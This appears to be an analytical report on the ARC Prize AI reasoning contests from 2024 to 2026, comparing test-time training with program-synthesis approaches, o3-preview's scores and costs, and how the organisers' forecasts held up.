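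The runners-up also tried quite different ideas:

- Franzen and colleagues described the ARChitects' winning Kaggle entry.
- Barbadillo's Omni-ARC, described in *Solution Summary*, combined both methods on Kaggle's hardware. Its model practised several related jobs, such as learning what a task's input grids look like, as well as predicting outputs.
- Fletcher-Hill's *Mini-ARC* tried small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models.
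- Puget adapted a recent transformer design, nGPT, to two-dimensional grids.
- Ouellette (2024), in *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI*, used neural networks to guide a search for programs, and wrote that the results were not yet competitive.

Ouellette later compared program writing with test-time training in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (2025). He found that a system that builds a program step by step, using the result of each step to choose the next, was better at combining familiar operations in new ways. He suggested that test-time training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

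### Whether the top scores needed both methods

The organisers wrote in their December technical report that all the top scores combined induction and transduction, and that either method alone reached only about 40%. The ARChitects' entry contradicts both statements, because it scored 53.5% with transduction alone. Franzen and colleagues describe every stage of their system, from the first fine-tuning to the choice of two answers, and no stage writes or runs a program for the task. Their depth-first search goes through possible output grids, not possible programs. Code was used only to prepare the training data, since hand-written generators produced Hodel's practice puzzles. After test-time training, even a 3-billion-weight model first trained only on those puzzles solved 218 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, or 54.5%.

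Berman's entry, which solved tasks entirely by writing Python functions, is also a counterexample, with a score of 53.6% on the semi-private set. It used far more computing than Kaggle allowed, but so did the other leaderboard entries. MindsAI's method, which scored 55.5%, is harder to classify without the code, though Li and colleagues cite MindsAI as advocates of direct prediction with test-time training. The 40% figure may come from Li and colleagues' own solvers, which scored 38% and 43% separately.

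The claim is easier to defend if it means that the top systems combined neural networks with program search. Knoop and Chollet had recommended this combination in October, before the final scores were in. They argued that neural networks are good at perception and intuition but poor at exact reasoning, which needs a search through programs. Greenblatt's and Berman's systems combine the two, because a language model proposes programs and ordinary software tests them, but the ARChitects' system doesn't fit even this reading of the claim.

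There is good evidence that adding the other method can improve a given system. Doing so raised Li and colleagues' score from 43% to 56.8%, and adding their program writer raised the MIT team's score on the public set by almost ten points. But on each leaderboard, the best entry known to use both methods finished behind one that used a single method. Barbadillo finished behind the ARChitects on Kaggle, and MIT and Cornell finished behind Berman on ARC-AGI-Pub. Barbadillo evidently thought there was more to gain. *05 Solution Summary*, an account of Barbadillo's work for the 2025 contest, describes another attempt to combine test-time training with program writing.

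Li and colleagues had also predicted that cleverer program search, or more training data for grid predictors, was unlikely to be fruitful, and that progress would require combining program search and grid prediction more closely. The ARChitects' 2025 system reached 71.6% on the same public tasks by direct prediction alone, 15 points above Li and colleagues' combined score. Scoring candidates from several views partly substituted for checking programs. In the team's 2024 test on 100 public tasks, the correct grid was among the candidates for 80 tasks, and the system chose it for 72.5. Franzen and colleagues later tried the method on Sudoku, where wrong answers are easy to spot. It solved 53% of 1,000 new puzzles and chose the correct solution whenever that solution was among the candidates.

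## Since December 2024: why nobody won the grand prize, and how the report's conclusions have held up

The best entries of 2024 finished about 30 points short of the grand prize, whether they wrote programs or predicted grids. The open-source rule can't explain this shortfall, because MindsAI, which lost first place under the rule, scored 55.5%, also too low for the grand prize. However, the rule may have kept other systems from being seen. ARC Prize knew of at least seven organisations with more than $1 million in funding that were working on the benchmark, and acknowledged that progress prizes would not persuade such companies to share their work. The unclaimed prize is therefore weak evidence of what companies could do in private.

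In December 2024, the limit on computing power looked unimportant because ARC-AGI-Pub allowed about 1,000 times as much computing as Kaggle, yet its best score, 53.6%, was similar to Kaggle's. ARC Prize took this as a sign that better algorithms count for a lot and that "massive compute may not be necessary". However, the scores came from different teams using different methods on different hidden tasks, and nobody ran the ARChitects' or MindsAI's system with 1,000 times the computing.

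The remaining explanation was that the methods were inadequate. ARC Prize called the failure to beat the benchmark in five months, despite large cash prizes, "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist".

### What 100 tasks can show

A score on 100 tasks is a sample, and another 100 tasks of the same kind would give a slightly different score. If a system can solve a share p of such tasks, the standard error of its score on n of them is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.54 and n = 100, this is √(0.54 × 0.46/100), or about 5 percentage points. The gap between 54% and 85% is about six times that, so bad luck can't explain it.

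MindsAI's two-point lead over the ARChitects may be due to chance. Both teams faced the same tasks, which removes some of the chance, but the difference is still only two tasks. If MindsAI solved 11 tasks that the ARChitects missed, and the ARChitects solved nine that MindsAI missed, that would be like getting 11 heads in 20 coin tosses. Scores also change when the same program runs again. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, repeatedly ran identical versions of a later contest system on 120 hidden tasks and found a standard deviation of 1.94 points.

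The private evaluation set had other weaknesses, which ARC Prize listed in the December report:

- All four contests since 2020 had used the same 100 tasks, and entrants had received around 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals a little about the hidden tasks, and a team that tries many variants and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck.
- Taken together, the entries in the 2020 contest had solved 49% of the tasks with some form of brute-force search, although no single entry scored above 20%. About half the set was therefore a poor test of anything else.
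- The evaluation sets seemed to differ in difficulty for people, though the evidence was anecdotal.

The organisers also described 49% as a score that brute-force search could have achieved in 2020. This is too generous, because 49% is the share of tasks that at least one entry solved, which is only an upper limit. A program that combined all the entries would still have had to choose which of their answers to submit.

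None of these weaknesses explains why nobody reached 85%, because overfitting raises scores and tasks that brute force can solve make the target easier to reach. Both people who tried the private tasks scored comfortably above 85%, so the target was within reach of a good solver.

### o3-preview passes 85%

On 20 December 2024, two weeks after the organisers declared the benchmark unbeaten, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives its results on the semi-private evaluation set at two levels of compute. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024) relays the public scores and the cost of the cheaper run.

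| Version | Semi-private set | Public set | First cost estimate per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 75.7% | 82.8% | About $17 |
| High compute (172 times as much) | 87.5% | 91.5% | About $3,000 |

The high-compute version of o3 made 1,024 attempts at each task. Its cost was a guess because OpenAI had not set a price. *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the organisers switched to the price of a similar model, o1-pro, which raised the estimate tenfold to about $30,000 per task. A Kaggle entry used about ten cents' worth of computing per task. If the same correction applies to the low-compute version, it too exceeded ARC-AGI-Pub's $10,000 limit.

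OpenAI could not have claimed the grand prize with this system because the contest had closed six weeks earlier, the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, and its code and weights were secret. Its score of 87.5% on 100 tasks is also not clearly above the 85% threshold, because the standard error is about 3 points.

According to ARC Prize, OpenAI had also trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 tasks. This complicates comparisons with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the organisers had tested using only simple prompts. It did not give OpenAI an unfair advantage over the Kaggle teams, who trained on the same puzzles and on hundreds of thousands of imitations of them.

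The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was different from the one tested earlier, which became known as o3-preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that the released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 with low reasoning effort and 53% with medium, which is about the same as the ARChitects' score.

The o3-preview results support half of the organisers' inference about computing power. At what everyone then took to be the same budget, the model scored 22 points more than Berman's system, so a better method mattered a great deal. Using 172 times as much computing power, or about 7.4 doublings, then added 11.8 points and took the model past 85%, but this was a gain of only 1.6 points per doubling.

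The claim that no solution existed was out of date within weeks, unless "solution" meant one cheap enough to run on Kaggle. Even a solution that cheap may have been closer than the leaderboard suggested. According to Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*, Chollet pointed out that ensembles already scored above 81% on ARC-AGI-1.

### A harder benchmark in 2025

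The organisers replaced the benchmark with ARC-AGI-2 for the next contest. It keeps the coloured grids, but most of its tasks combine two or more rules, and its designers removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve. It uses 120 semi-private tasks for the standings during a contest and a separate set of 120 private tasks for the final scores, so entrants can no longer tune their programs to the set that decides the winner. *ARC Prize 2025*, the organisers' report on the second contest, states that each task was solved by at least two people from the general public.

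AI systems' scores started again near zero on ARC-AGI-2. The released version of o3 scored no more than 3% at either effort level, and by June 2025 ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* described "common and complete failure" on the benchmark among models from every major laboratory.

The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams, about as many as in 2024. NVARC won with 24.03%, at 20 cents per task, as ARC Prize reported. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. MindsAI came third with 12.64%, and this time published its code. Nobody came near the 85% needed for the grand prize, so the organisers carried it over.

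NVARC's members were Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget of NVIDIA; Puget had been a runner-up for the 2024 paper prize. They used a language model with 4 billion weights, trained it on millions of augmented puzzles, and retrained it on each hidden task. Nguyen and Trinh describe this as following the ARChitects' design. The open-source rule worked as Knoop and Chollet had wanted, because NVARC improved on the ARChitects' published 2024 winner and beat them with the improved version.

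Systems built on commercial models, which the Kaggle rules excluded, improved much faster. In December 2025 the company Poetiq reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for under $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. By mid-2026 a system from the company Imbue had reached 95.1% at $8.71 per task, the highest score in a comparison in *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026). The same paper cautions that the models may have seen the public tasks in training and that scores on hidden tasks could differ.

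Hiding the tasks may not fully solve this problem. *ARC Prize 2025* warns that newer models may have absorbed ARC-like data during training. A model that has seen thousands of similar puzzles can recognise the format and the usual kinds of rule, even if each hidden task is new. A high score is then weaker evidence that the model can learn from a few examples. The same objection applies to the 2024 winners, who deliberately made similar puzzles for practice.

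### Four teams pass 85% in 2026

The results of the 2026 contest came out on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and three other teams also passed the 85% target, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. With 120 tasks, the standard error of Chen's score is about 2.6 points, so it is clearly above the target. Tufa Labs, the company that MindsAI had joined, came second. All the winning programs are open-source and run without an internet connection.

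| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| Graphics processors | One P100 or two T4s | Four L4s | Four L4s |
| Hidden tasks in 12 hours | 100 | 240 | 240 |
| Best eligible private score | 53.5% | 24.03% | 91.25% |
| Eligible teams at 85% or above | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A 2026 entry had about three minutes per task, less than half the time allowed in 2024, but it ran on four newer processors with a total of 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 32 for the ARChitects. The extra memory let entrants use larger models, but the hardware can't explain the rise from 24% to 91%, because the 2025 entrants had it too.

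Better open models seem to explain part of that rise. Nguyen and Trinh compared three on the contest machine, using the semi-private tasks. An updated NVARC model, trained further on real tasks and retrained on each hidden task, averaged 33.06%. Qwen3.8-27B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached 44.03%. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reached 56.67%. It has 125 billion weights but uses only 6 billion of them for each token, which makes it fast for its size. Even at half a byte per weight, the full model would take about 62 gigabytes, nearly twice the memory the ARChitects had. Nguyen and Trinh had to remove some of its parts to leave enough working memory on the newer machine.

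Larger models did not always score higher, however. Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. That is slightly above the average of the improved NVARC system, whose model is about 50 times larger.

The contest had also grown, with 8,466 teams submitting 98,208 entries across its ARC-AGI-2 competition and a new one on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games with unstated rules. The organisers now required teams to release their code before receiving an official private score, so a team could no longer see that score and then decide to keep its method secret, as MindsAI had done.

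EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the first ARC-AGI grand prize. This award differed from the 2024 grand prize, which required a score of 85%. In an early version of the 2026 rules, ARC Prize promised the grand prize to the top scorer, whatever the score, because this was the last official contest on ARC-AGI-2. In a later version, it offered $275,000 for the best written account of a solution, judged on six criteria, and a separate $150,000 bonus for reaching 85%. Neither version required 85% for the grand prize, though Chen's score on the new benchmark would have met the 2024 threshold.

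### The December report's forecasts

The organisers had estimated that a system like Greenblatt's would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize said would cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks. Nobody has run that experiment. The cost was about right for o3-preview, which would have cost $3 million for 100 tasks at the revised price. But the estimate was far too pessimistic about what program writing would require with better models. Poetiq's system also has a language model write code, runs it, and corrects the errors. Imbue's system does this by mutating programs, and its cost of $8.71 per task is far too little to pay for 100 million programs.

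ARC Prize also expected every frontier AI system to adopt program synthesis, or closely related search techniques, within 12 to 24 months. Whether that happened depends on what counts as a program. As Willison noted, Chollet interpreted o3 as searching through programs written in ordinary language, where each chain of reasoning is a candidate procedure for solving the task. By that definition the forecast came true early, since reasoning at length before answering soon became normal for leading models, but so broad a definition makes the forecast easy to satisfy. Systems that other companies build around commercial models commonly write code and test it on the demonstration pairs, but it is much harder to confirm that the models do this internally.

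The organisers expected program search that used neural networks to outperform brute-force search, which had done about as well in 2024. It has since done so, at least in scores. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program searcher with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, against Poetiq's 75%, though it cost only a few thousandths of a cent per task. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on Kaggle. Nguyen and Trinh's average for the released NVARC model alone was 28.96%, so the gain is not much larger than the variation between identical runs.

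ARC Prize's related prediction, that a score would soon mean little without the computing budget behind it, has held up better. Its reasoning was that any search does better with more computing. Qwen3.8-27B scored 22.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at low reasoning effort and 42.4% at the highest, according to figures from the organisers that Nguyen and Trinh cite. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now plots every score against cost per task, but scores also depend on the software used with the model. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard software and 100% with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next.

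The forecast about test-time training has held up worst. ARC Prize expected it to be the main way for language models to handle unfamiliar tasks, and thought that it or a derivative would become popular in products from 2026. Test-time training did win the 2025 contest, and it remains a cheap way to get a decent score. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch at test time, in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. The model solved 44% of the public evaluation set, and the whole run cost 67 cents.

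But in Nguyen and Trinh's experiments, both reasoning models, whose weights stayed the same for every task, beat the retrained NVARC model on the same machine. The leading commercial entries also relied on longer reasoning or on writing and revising code. Some companies may retrain models on a user's task without disclosing it, but there is little public sign of this. One likely reason is that test-time training is hard to build into a product, as the organisers had pointed out. A company would have to adjust and store separate weights for each job, whereas a model that reasons for longer can serve everyone with the same weights.
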